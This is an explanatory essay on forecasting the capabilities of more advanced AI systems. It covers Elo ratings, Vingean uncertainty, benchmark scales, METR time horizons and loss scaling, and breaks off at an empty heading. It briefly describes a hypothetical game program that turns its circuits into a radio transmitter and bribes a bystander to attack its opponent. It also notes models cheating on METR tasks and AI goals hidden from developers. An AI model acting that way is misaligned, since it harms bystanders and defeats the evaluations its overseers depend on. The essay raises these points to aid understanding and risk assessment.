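# Forecasting what a more capable AI system will achieve without simulating its reasoning

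## Why results can be predicted when the reasoning cannot

Outcome prediction means forecasting what a system will achieve without forecasting the steps it will take. AI researchers need it because the usual way to forecast a process, modeling it and running the model forward, does not work here. Nobody can write down in advance the reasoning of a system that reasons better than they do, and often the system does not exist yet. AI developers and governments still have to decide what safeguards a new model will need. Outcome prediction is older than modern AI, and chess is the easiest example of why it can work.

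### Deep Blue and the spectator

In 1997 Deep Blue, a chess computer built by IBM, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in a match. If an ordinary club player could predict Deep Blue's move in every position, she could play those moves herself and play as well as Deep Blue. She can't play nearly that well, so there must be positions in which she can't predict its move. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, states that less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones in domains too complicated for perfect play. This doesn't apply to tic-tac-toe, because anyone who knows the basic strategy already plays perfectly, and no opponent, however intelligent, can play better.

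The principle is named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who proposed a story about the first human with artificially amplified intelligence. His editor, John Campbell, turned it down, telling him "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) presents this unpredictability as an impossibility result for AI safety. The principle concerns prediction without running the machine. One reader of the Arbital entry objected that a person could work through Deep Blue's program with pencil and paper, which is true but amounts to running the machine very slowly. It also can't be done for a model that nobody has trained yet.

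The spectator is still confident that Deep Blue will win. Being less sure of the actions than of the result is called Vingean uncertainty, and Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* gives an argument about where the confidence comes from. Suppose the spectator assigns a probability to each of Deep Blue's legal moves. Even if she knows nothing about chess, she can be well calibrated by giving each of twenty legal moves 5%, because over many positions her 5% guesses will come true 5% of the time. If she knows some chess, she will give higher probabilities to moves that look reasonable. Now suppose a second player, RandomBlue, picks each move at random according to her probabilities. Before any given move, her forecast is the same for both players. But if she played them herself, she would expect to lose to Deep Blue and have a good chance against RandomBlue.

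So her belief about the result takes into account that Deep Blue selects moves because they lead to a win, which her beliefs about the moves leave out. She has this gap because she cannot follow every line to the end of the game, as a reasoner with unlimited computing power could. The gap affects how she should respond to a move she thought unlikely. If Deep Blue plays it, she should suspect that it has found a better move than any she saw, and that her side stands worse than she believed. If RandomBlue plays it, the random draw has probably produced a bad move, and she should expect to win sooner.

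Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, makes the point with human players in *Belief in Intelligence*, on the site Read the Sequences. He is too weak a player to tell Kasparov's chess from a lesser grandmaster's, and would guess the same next move for either. When he calls Kasparov the better player, he means that he puts more probability on final positions in which Kasparov has won. In his other example, a friend drives him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He cannot predict a single turn, but he would not have got into the car if he could not predict that they would arrive. To predict that, he has to believe that the friend wants him to catch the flight, plans competently and knows the roads, but he does not need to know the roads himself.

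### A rating is a forecast

How confident should the spectator be? The rating system that the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo devised for the United States Chess Federation, which adopted it in 1960, gives a number. Every player has a rating, and if one player leads another by *d* points, then

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where the expected score is the probability of a win plus half the probability of a draw. For a lead of 400 points the exponent is −1, so the expected score is 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91: some 91 points from a hundred games. A lead of 200 points gives 0.76, a lead of 100 gives 0.64, and equal ratings give 0.5. Each additional 400 points multiplies the odds by ten.

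The formula uses only the players' ratings, which are calculated from who scored what against whom and include nothing about openings, style or depth of calculation. After a game, a player's rating changes by K × (actual score − expected score), where K is a constant, 10 for the top players. With that K, a player rated 400 points above their opponent who only draws loses about four points. Because the method needs only results, it works as well for a machine as for a person, provided that both play in the same pool. A rating measures strength only relative to the other players in that pool.

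Elo forecasts are imperfect. The international federation, FIDE (2021), uses a table based on a slightly different curve, which gives an expected score of 0.92 for a 400-point lead, and counts larger leads as 400. ChessBase, in *What's Wrong With the Elo System?*, looked up 22,150 games from 2017 to 2019 in which a player rated in the 1900s met one rated in the 1400s. The table predicted that the favourites would score 92%, but they scored 86.6%. Elo's formula gives that score for a lead of about 325 points, whereas the actual leads averaged around 500. *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations* (Milvang, 2024) describes a similar mismatch in an earlier analysis of 53,305 tournaments. FIDE compressed its ratings in March 2024 to bring them back into line with results. The forecasts identified the right favourite but overstated the favourite's expected score, and checking them against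 more results was enough to reveal the error.

Ken Thompson, a Bell Labs engineer and co-creator of Unix, took Elo's formula for comparing existing players and used it to estimate how strong a better chess machine would be. He had his computer Belle, then the world champion among chess programs, play copies of itself that searched one ply (one move by one side) deeper. *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000) reports that in the series Thompson published in 1982, which covered depths of three to eight plies, each extra ply added an average of 246 rating points. In a second series, run with Joe Condon and covering four to nine plies, the average gain was 217. Thompson later recalled roughly extrapolating from such figures that a machine searching 12 or 13 plies could compete for the world title. He made that estimate without knowing what moves the machine would play.

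The data were thin, though. In one match, the five-ply Belle scored 14.5 out of 20 against the four-ply version. That converts to a lead of about 170 rating points, but with only twenty games the 95% range runs from roughly 20 points to more than 400. Heinz reviewed all the published experiments of this type and concluded that none had enough games to measure the differences with confidence. His own experiment used 17,150 games between versions of the commercial program Fritz 6, at depths of 5 to 12 plies. It showed, with 95% confidence, that extra depth brings diminishing returns. As both sides searched deeper, the version with the extra depth won less often and drew more often, so a straight line through Thompson's early points would eventually have overestimated playing strength.

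### What such a forecast needs

In all these cases, the forecaster knows the goal and has a record of comparable contests, and the next contest takes place under the same conditions as the earlier ones. Chess has all three features, and the forecaster also knows that a game can only end in a win, a draw or a loss.

Without the goal, competence alone tells a forecaster little about where things will end up. Arbital's illustration is a giant alien machine that somebody finds abandoned. From its hard metal pipes and superconducting cables an engineer could infer that capable designers built it, and that it moves energy around efficiently, and still have no idea what it is for. (The possibility that an AI system has goals its developers do not know about limits risk assessment in the same way.)

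The other difficulty is that the forecaster may not have listed all the options. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* asks how someone in the eleventh century would expect a house to be cooled. Running river water over the surfaces would make sense to them, but they could look at a sketch of an air conditioner and not see why it would work, because they would lack the physics. They could still forecast that the house will be cooler, but it would be much harder to forecast side effects, costs or what else the same physics makes possible. Even in tic-tac-toe, a player's options in the real world go beyond the legal moves. A program that found a way to turn its circuits into a radio transmitter could bribe a bystander to attack the other player, which a forecast of a draw would not have included. A system that is weaker than humans overall can also produce this kind of surprise if it searches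 where they rarely look.

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) worked out exactly how far an idealised agent's past behaviour determines what it will do once conditions change. The agent has an internal causal model of its world and takes whichever decision has the highest expected utility according to that model. For its training environment, the model gives the correct probabilities for the effects of every decision. An observer sees the agent's decisions and their effects but cannot see the model. Somebody then intervenes and fixes a variable Z at the value z. Bellot et al. call the agent weakly predictable if the observer can now rule out at least one decision, whatever model the agent has, and strongly predictable if she can rule out all but one.

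Put utility Y on a scale from 0 to 1 and leave aside any further information about the situation. The condition then becomes quite simple. The observer can exclude decision d* if and only if there is another decision d for which

P_d(z) · E_d[Y | z] > P_d*(z) · E_d*[Y | z] + 1 − P_d*(z)

Here P_d(z) is how often Z already had the value z in training under decision d, and E_d[Y | z] is the average utility in those cases. The left side is the lowest utility d can yield, assuming zero utility in every case where Z had a different value in training. The right side is the highest utility d* can yield, assuming full utility wherever Z had a different value.

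The paper's running example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, here called A and B. In the training data, 40% of patients have blood pressure at a certain level. All of these patients do well on A, and half do well on B. The hospital now wants to use the system for patients who take a second drug that puts everybody's blood pressure at that level. B could still be the better treatment for them, because nobody has seen what happens when the drug moves the other 60% of patients to the new level. A is certain to succeed with only 40% of the new patients, while B could succeed with as many as 80%, if it helps all of that 60% as well as the 20% it is known to help. Bellot and colleagues give two models that reproduce the training data exactly. In one, A succeeds with 80% of the new patients and B with 20%, while in the other, A succeeds with 40% and B with 80%. An observer cannot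 tell which model the AI has learned, and so cannot say which treatment it will pick.

Whether the observer can exclude a decision depends on how common the new situation was in the old data. With the same success rates, the inequality would exclude B if more than two thirds of the training patients had the blood pressure in question. Experience of several environments also tightens the bounds. The bounds loosen if the agent pursues a proxy for the utility that the observer measures, and they become uninformative if nothing is known about how the proxy and the utility are related. The most pessimistic theorem shows that if the agent learns that something about Z has changed and the observer does not know what, the observer cannot exclude any decision, however long the record is.

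This standard is severe because it requires a proof about a single decision that holds for every model that fits the data. Most forecasters would accept a probability for some aggregate, such as the share of a thousand tasks that a system completes. They can get that probability by assuming that new cases resemble old ones, but the theorems show that the record of behaviour alone cannot justify this assumption.

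### The outside view and its critics

Psychologists met the same assumption in their work on planning. In the 1970s Daniel Kahneman led a team writing a school textbook on judgement and decision making. After about a year he asked everyone to write down privately how long the rest would take. The answers clustered around two years, but the book took eight more. As Kahneman recounts in *Beware the 'inside view'*, after collecting the estimates he asked the team's curriculum expert, Seymour Fox, how similar teams had fared. Fox said that about 40% had never finished, and that he could think of none that had finished in less than seven years or more than ten. He also ranked the present team slightly below average. Fox's own estimate had been as optimistic as the others because he had not thought to apply what he knew of other teams to this one.

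The team had reasoned from its plan and the particulars of the case, a method Kahneman and Amos Tversky called the inside view. The outside view ignores the particulars and starts from the statistics of similar cases. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, argued that decision makers tend to treat each problem as unique and neglect past statistics, which makes their forecasts too optimistic. Fox's figures came from his memory alone, and Kahneman himself says their accuracy was a fluke. He claims only that a well-chosen class of similar cases gives a rough estimate, which the forecaster then adjusts for what is special about the case.

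A forecast based on similar cases depends heavily on which cases are chosen. Valuers, for example, estimate what an unsold house is worth from comparable houses, and the estimate can change considerably depending on which houses they count as comparable. Yudkowsky complains that people forecasting AI pick the reference class that gives the answer they want, then claim the authority of forecasting research for it. He says that research had people predict new cases of the same kind as the past ones, such as how late they would be with this year's Christmas presents, given how late they were in other years. If a new case differs from the members of the class more than they differ from one another, he proposes treating the argument as an analogy and giving it only as much weight as an analogy deserves.

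Daniel Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo "Outside View"*, wants to drop the term "outside view". He listed what people around him used it to mean, including trend extrapolation, deference to experts, averages of several methods and distrust of anything that sounds like science fiction. He roughly estimated that only a fifth of the uses involved a comparison class. He accepts the use of comparison classes, but objects that their good reputation makes everything else on the list seem more credible. Somebody had told him that the outside view is the only way to think about the arrival of human-level AI, since nobody has ever seen it happen. He thought this was exactly backwards, because the outside view is strongest where there are many past cases.

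Other forecasters answered that past cases never exactly match the one being predicted. Even the Christmas forecast assumes that this year is like the last ten, and someone had to choose how many years to include. In their view, forecasting AI requires the same kind of judgement, though to a different degree, and comparison classes are no easier to skew toward a preferred answer than other tools. One reviewer of Kokotajlo's essay added that people also misuse the words "truth" and "entropy", and that it would be enough to ask a speaker which class they mean.

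That reply seems right, but how well it applies depends on what is being forecast. The arrival of human-level AI has no past cases, so any reference class chosen for it is an analogy in Yudkowsky's sense. For the next language model's score on an existing test, there are dozens of earlier models with scores on the same test. A forecaster can hide the latest scores, predict them from the rest and measure the error, so the choice of reference class can be tested as well as argued about. This does not protect against a change that has no precedent in the record.

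### How developers make and test a language model

Whether two language models are comparable depends on how their developers built and tested them. A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. In pretraining, the developer runs a huge body of text through the model, split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The model's loss is its average penalty on unseen text for assigning low probability to the actual next token. Loss falls so regularly as the amount of computation grows that researchers can fit a formula to it. Pretraining is the stage most like rated chess, because the target is known and the measure stays the same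 from one model to the next as long as the test text and the tokens do.

Post-training makes the text predictor useful. The developer first trains it on examples of good answers, then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task and is trained to produce more of the kinds that score well. The score may come from human raters, another model or an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Developers publish much less about this stage and change their methods from one model to the next, so the record is harder to use for forecasting.

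A model's parameters normally stay fixed after training, but its results can still improve. Users can increase inference compute by letting the model write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or by having it make many attempts and keep the best. Thompson's experiments with Belle also varied inference compute, since his deeper searchers ran the same program for longer. Most models that carry out long tasks also work inside a scaffold, a control program that gives the model its task, passes its commands to tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter, and feeds the results back.

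A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method. The score depends on the model's parameters, the inference compute and the scaffold. A model that fails a programming task with one attempt and no tools may well pass it with a code interpreter and fifty attempts. A forecast of the next model's score can therefore be checked only if the forecaster specifies which combination of these the testers will use.

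## Choosing the quantity to forecast and its scale

Two people could honestly disagree about whether a forecast came true, even one as specific as "the best AI model will pass 60% of a programming benchmark by the end of next year." They may have looked at tests with different tools or inference compute. The benchmark's maintainers may have replaced some faulty tasks, and a model released in December may get its first score in February. So before fitting any curve, the forecaster has to specify the system, its tools and inference compute, the tasks and their version, the scoring method, and whether the deadline applies to the model's release or to the published score.

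A forecast of the longest time horizon METR will have published by some date is partly a forecast of METR's workload. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. Its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* shows how much the tester has to decide. Staff choose a scaffold by trying the model on a small development set, then run the model six times on each task of a larger set, up to a limit on tokens and time. Afterwards they look for runs in which the model cheated, and human reviewers decide which of these to rescore. This all takes at least one to two weeks, and METR does not manage to measure every model. In spring 2026 the page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as having no measurement.

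The choice of tasks can matter more than the choice of model. When METR (2026) moved to a larger task suite in January, its time horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, although the models had not changed. METR revised its measurements again in November (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added more open-ended tasks and some that would take people far longer than any in the original suite. An earlier forecast of "METR's time horizon" that didn't name a suite could now refer to more than one number.

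### Accuracy and log-odds

The simplest quantity to forecast is accuracy, the share of tasks a model passes. It is easy to check, but what a percentage point means depends on the starting score. Going from 2% to 4% doubles a model's successes, while going from 50% to 52% increases them by only 4%. Accuracy also cannot exceed 100%, so a rising straight line fitted to past scores will eventually predict an impossible score.

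Log-odds remove the ceiling. If *p* is the share of tasks passed, the odds of success are *p*/(1 − *p*), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio:

log-odds = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, and lower scores have negative log-odds: −3.89 for 2%, −3.18 for 4%, −2.20 for 10%, −1.99 for 12% and −1.39 for 20%. The rise from 2% to 4% is 0.71, nearly as large as the rise from 10% to 20%, which is 0.81. The rise from 10% to 12% is only 0.20, although it is also two percentage points. The scale is symmetrical, so a rise from 96% to 98%, which halves the failures, is also 0.71. Elo chess ratings are log-odds in different units, with 400 points equal to ln 10, or 2.30.

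The scale affects the forecast even when forecasters agree about the data. Suppose the best score on a benchmark rose from 10% to 20% last year. A forecaster who expects the score to rise by another ten percentage points each year predicts 30%, 40% and 50% for the next three years. One who expects its log-odds to rise by another 0.81 each year predicts 36%, 56% and 74%. The two scores don't determine which assumption is better, but past benchmarks can show which tends to do better.

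Log-odds magnify luck near the ends of the scale. On a benchmark of 100 tasks, one lucky answer that lifts a score from 2% to 3% raises the log-odds by 0.42, while one that lifts it from 50% to 51% raises them by 0.04. Scores of exactly 0% and 100% have no finite log-odds. The real floor and ceiling may also differ from 0% and 100%. Random guessing earns about 25% on a four-option multiple-choice test, and wrong answers in a benchmark's key may limit even a perfect model to 95%. A forecaster has to rescale such scores before converting them to log-odds.

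### A capability index

A single benchmark is useful for only a few years. Weak models all score near zero on it and strong ones all score near the top, so it cannot compare GPT-2 with GPT-5. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines many benchmarks into one scale. The idea comes from educational testing, where examiners compare students who took different tests.

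Each model *m* gets one number, its ability *C_m*. Each benchmark *b* gets two: a difficulty *D_b* and a slope *α_b*. An S-shaped curve links them:

score(*m*, *b*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α_b*(*C_m* − *D_b*)))

A model whose ability *C_m* equals the benchmark's difficulty *D_b* scores 50%. The slope *α_b* determines how quickly scores rise around that point, and it is steep if the benchmark's tasks are all about equally hard. The log-odds of the score equal *α_b*(*C_m* − *D_b*), so the curve becomes a straight line on that scale.

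Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairs. A program starts with every ability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them all together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones, with a small penalty for extreme values. It doesn't use release dates or training compute. The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary, because adding the same amount to every ability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues fix both by giving WinoGrande, an old test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

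An invented example shows how stitching benchmarks together works. An easy benchmark has difficulty 0 and slope 1. Model X scores 88% on it, which is 2 in log-odds, so X has ability 2. Model Y scores 73%, or 1 in log-odds, so Y has ability 1. Both also take a hard benchmark, on which X scores 27% (−1) and Y scores 5% (about −3). Their abilities differ by 1 and their log-odds by 2, so the hard benchmark has a slope of 2. Its difficulty is 2.5, since 2 × (2 − 2.5) = −1. A newer model, Z, takes only the hard benchmark and scores 73%. Solving 2 × (*C* − 2.5) = 1 gives Z an ability of 3, and the curve predicts that Z would score 95% on the easy benchmark.

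A forecast uses the same calculation. If the forecaster expects the next model to have an ability of 3.5, the hard benchmark's curve gives log-odds of 2 × (3.5 − 2.5) = 2, or a predicted score of 88%.

The research group Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses the same curve but estimates a range of plausible values for each number, and sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150. It gives WeirdML and ARC-AGI the same estimated difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21, so the same index value implies different scores on the two benchmarks. A model at 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model at 150 should score 59% and 72%. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI. Scores differ even more when the benchmarks are not equally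 difficult. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-5 mini at its medium setting has an index of about 142, and it scored 78% on a mock mathematics olympiad qualifier and 19% on FrontierMath, a set of much harder problems.

Describing each model's ability with one number is a strong simplification. The main evidence for it is that models which do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks, and 0.68 between benchmarks from different subject areas. On benchmarks with more than 25 results, the curves of Ho and colleagues accounted for an average of 71% of the variation in scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5 beat its predicted score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, while several Claude models fell short of theirs on GeoBench, which uses images. A forecaster who knows which company built the next model can adjust for such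 patterns. New, very hard benchmarks are a worse problem. Nearly all the models tested so far score close to zero on them, so the position of the curve's steep part is largely a guess, and Ho and colleagues think their method puts such benchmarks somewhat too high.

### Time horizons

Most people can understand what a two-hour task is, but not what an index score of 155 means. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced METR's time horizon for this reason. The time horizon also starts with a set of tasks, but each task has a length, which is the time a skilled person needs to complete it. This length describes the task's difficulty, not how long a model works on it. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

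The version of the suite that METR used for most of 2026 has 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do the tasks as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the models. Each task typically gets about four attempts, according to Nguyen and Fithian (2026) in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. METR drops the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which is the ordinary average on a logarithmic scale, so times of one hour and four hours average to two hours. For 29% of the tasks, METR has no usable times and relies on an expert's estimate. Measured times are scarcest among the long tasks. Only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more have them, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*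 (2026).

METR then fits a curve to each model's successes and failures. If *t* is the human time for a task, the model's probability of success is

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

This is the S-shaped curve again, with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty. The fitting program sets *h* and *β* to make the observed results as likely as possible, giving less weight to tasks from large families of similar tasks. At *t* = *h* the probability is 50%, so *h* is the 50% horizon. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, which the curve reaches at *t* = *h* / 4^(1/*β*).

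METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in early 2026, correspond to an *h* of 12 hours and a *β* of about 0.6. The 80% horizon is then 12 hours divided by 10, or about 70 minutes. For a four-hour task, the odds of success are 3^0.6, or 1.9 to 1, which is a 66% chance.

That 66% mostly reflects uncertainty about the task. METR's example is GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that 83% of the model-and-task pairs across the data set had the same result in every run, whereas METR's curves would produce about 60% if the runs were independent. Running a model again on a task it has failed therefore helps less than one would expect from the curve.

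### How far the horizons can be off

The horizon of a strong model is a rough measurement. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the 95% interval for the 12 hours of Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval reflects mainly which tasks happen to be in the suite. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, METR (2026) tried out other choices that an analyst could reasonably have made:

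| Analysis | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 12 hours |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as a success | 9 hours |
| Other curve shapes | down to about 8 hours |
| Correction for noise in the human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Publicly available tasks left out | 7 hours 11 minutes |

A model can get a shorter horizon by passing more of the very short tasks. The standard curve makes success on those tasks almost certain, so the program flattens it to fit even a few failures. A flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length, and because no task in the suite is longer than 30 hours, there are few results at that end to keep the curve low. The drop in the last row comes almost entirely from a handful of research-engineering tasks on which Opus 4.6 did much better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public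 tasks, and METR takes the drop as a sign of how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

The human times are noisy too. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert guesses within a factor of four. The longest listed times are probably too long, because tasks whose times were overestimated are more likely to be among the longest. METR's correction for this is very uncertain, and for the strongest models it could not rule out any reduction between zero and 60%.

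The 80% horizon is less reliable. In METR's tests, other curve shapes raise it by up to 100%. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argues that it is about ten times too long once the analysis allows tasks of equal length to differ in difficulty. Until this is resolved, a forecast stated as an 80% horizon also needs to name the fitting method.

Nguyen and Fithian questioned whether a task's difficulty for a model rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes people. In October 2026 they refitted the results of 26 AI models on the 228 tasks with a spline, a flexible curve. They used the same curve shape for all the models and required only that it never fall as tasks get longer. The curve was close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. In that range, a task that takes people ten times as long is hardly any harder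 for a model, so raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. On all twelve measures they used, the spline also predicted results better than the straight line did for task families left out of the fit.

The correction matters most for models of the GPT-4 era, whose horizons lie between 2 and 15 minutes. The straight and bent curves almost coincide for the strongest models. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability without converting it into minutes. After rescaling, these estimates matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), so METR's chart may be a good chart of ability on these tasks even where its labels in minutes are wrong. Nguyen and Fithian add that there is no basis for assuming the line stays straight for tasks longer than those in the suite.

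At the end of November 2026, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler examined the human task times behind METR's horizons in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. Carrying the uncertainty about each task's length through to the final figures widened the horizons' intervals by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people doing the same task would move all the horizons by a factor of 2.3, up or down. Accounting for people's failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%, whereas most of METR's corrections lower them. The best horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

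A forecaster can generally rely on the growth rate of the horizon considerably more than on its level. If all the human times are too long by the same factor, all the horizons are too long by that factor too, but their doubling time does not change. The exception is an error that grows with task length, which would change the doubling time. METR may, for instance, have given its harder tasks to its stronger people, and ErnestScribbler could not test for that without data that METR has not released. Small gaps between models mean little. In a January note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) sees little sense in caring whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

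### No scale has natural units

Better data would remove many of these errors, but it could not show that equal steps on any of these scales are equal steps in ability. Physics explains why a degree Celsius is the same amount of warming at any temperature, and no theory does this for AI capability. Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, meaning that a gain from 140 to 150 should in theory be as impressive as one from 100 to 110. This assumes that every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve, differing only in difficulty and slope. Curves of another shape might fit the scores about as well but would space the models differently.

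Treating capability as proportional to the time horizon in hours leads to odd conclusions. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 5 hours, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about 12. Measured in hours, that single update would be a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. On a logarithmic scale it is a little over one doubling, which seems more sensible, although it is hard to justify that scale on any other grounds. Ho and colleagues found that their ability index rises roughly in line with the logarithm of the time horizon, so the same progress looks steady on a chart of the index and sharply accelerating on a chart of hours.

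The choice of benchmarks also distorts measured progress. People design new benchmarks to tell current models apart, so the tests change along with the models. If most new benchmarks reward long reasoning just as developers start to train for it, an index built from them will show faster progress, partly because the tests changed.

The objection seems correct, and it rules out claims such as "twice as capable", but it affects forecasts much less. The spacing of the scale does not change which of two models is ahead or when a model first passes a stated level. For example, the truth of "A public model will pass half of this benchmark by June" does not depend on whether the forecaster worked in accuracy, log-odds or index points. Claims about speed depend more on the scale, because a gradual acceleration on one scale can be steady progress on another. A sudden change of slope remains after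 any smooth rescaling, but it can still come from a bend in the scale itself, such as the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, or from a change in the benchmarks at about the same time.

For extrapolation, the forecaster can test scales the same way as reference classes and keep the one that best predicts the hidden scores. The forecaster can then use the curve to convert the result back into a score on a named benchmark that someone will run. The benchmark's range also needs to extend above the forecast. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, but by May METR warned that its suite could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

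## Predicting loss from training compute

Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that pretraining loss has remained a useful measure of progress, while many benchmarks have become obsolete. Loss is also unusually easy to forecast because it falls so regularly as training compute increases.

### What loss measures

To measure a model's loss, a tester takes text that the developer kept out of training and records the probability the model gives to each token, given all the tokens before it. For a text of *n* tokens, *t*₁ to *t*ₙ, the loss is

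*L* = −(1/*n*) × Σ ln *p*(*t*ᵢ | *t*₁ … *t*ᵢ₋₁)

where the sum runs over all *n* tokens. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains this with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The negative logarithm of that probability is the penalty, which is 0 for a probability of 100%, 0.11 for 90%, 0.69 for 50% and 2.30 for 10%. If a text has three tokens and the model gives them 90%, 50% and 10%, its loss is the average of the last three penalties, or 1.03.

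Perplexity is *e* to the power of the loss, here 2.8. On average, the model is as unsure as if it had to choose among 2.8 equally likely tokens. Researchers also call the loss log-perplexity for this reason, and sometimes call it cross-entropy. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, prefers to think of it as compression, and points out in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that a good predictor is equivalent to a good compressor. A file format can use short codes for the tokens the model expects, and at a loss of 1.03 it would need about 1.5 bits per token on average.

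Because loss is an average, it can hide mistakes. In a text of 1,000 tokens, a model that is nearly certain of 999 and gives the last one a probability of 0.1% has a loss of only 0.007, even if that last token is the answer to the question. In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this for copying strings of zeros and ones. If a model of the most common type copies the start of some endless string correctly and with high confidence, however long that start is, then there are other strings that it copies wrongly at nearly the same low loss. They tested Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, on one string of all zeros and another that ended in a one. As the strings got longer, the model's chance of copying the second string correctly fell sharply, while its losses on the two strings moved closer together.

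Loss depends on confidence as well as accuracy, so a more accurate model can have a higher loss. A model that always answers yes-or-no questions with 80% confidence and is right 80% of the time has a loss of 0.50. A model that is right 85% of the time but always 99% confident has a loss of 0.70.

### A curve with three numbers

The usual formula for loss as a function of training compute *C* is

*L*(*C*) = *L*₀ + *A* × *C*^(−*b*)

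*L*₀ is the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute, because text is not fully predictable. For example, someone who has read half of a program cannot know what the programmer will call the next variable. The second term is the reducible part of the loss. *A* sets its size, and *b* sets how quickly it shrinks as compute grows.

With *b* = 0.05, ten times as much compute multiplies the reducible part by 10^(−0.05), or 0.891, which is a cut of about 11%. Halving the reducible part takes 2^20 times as much compute, or about a million times. In an invented example, *L*₀ is 0.5 and a small training run of 10^20 operations reaches a loss of 1.5:

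| Training compute (operations) | Reducible part | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 1.000 | 1.500 |
| 10^21 | 0.891 | 1.391 |
| 10^22 | 0.794 | 1.294 |
| 10^24 | 0.631 | 1.131 |

The developer first settles on a recipe that covers the model's design, the mix of training text, and rules for how the model's size, the amount of text and the training settings change with compute. The developer then uses it to train a series of small models, each with several times the compute of the one before, and measures their losses on the same held-out text. A program finds the values of *L*₀, *A* and *b* that best fit the measurements. If *L*₀ is right, the logarithm of (*L* − *L*₀) falls in a straight line against the logarithm of compute. The forecast is the loss on the fitted curve at the compute planned for the large run, and the developer later checks it against the loss that run reaches. If that loss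 is well above the curve, the run may have a bug or bad data.

The floor *L*₀ is the hardest of the three numbers to estimate, because the losses of the small runs are all far above it. Suppose a forecaster has only the first three rows of the table, assumes that the floor is zero, and draws a curve through the first and third. This curve misses the second row by only 0.002, which random variation between runs could easily hide. For 10^24 operations, it gives a loss of 1.117 instead of 1.131. In this example, a developer would need 57% more compute to lower the loss by that difference of 0.014.

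### From Kaplan to GPT-4

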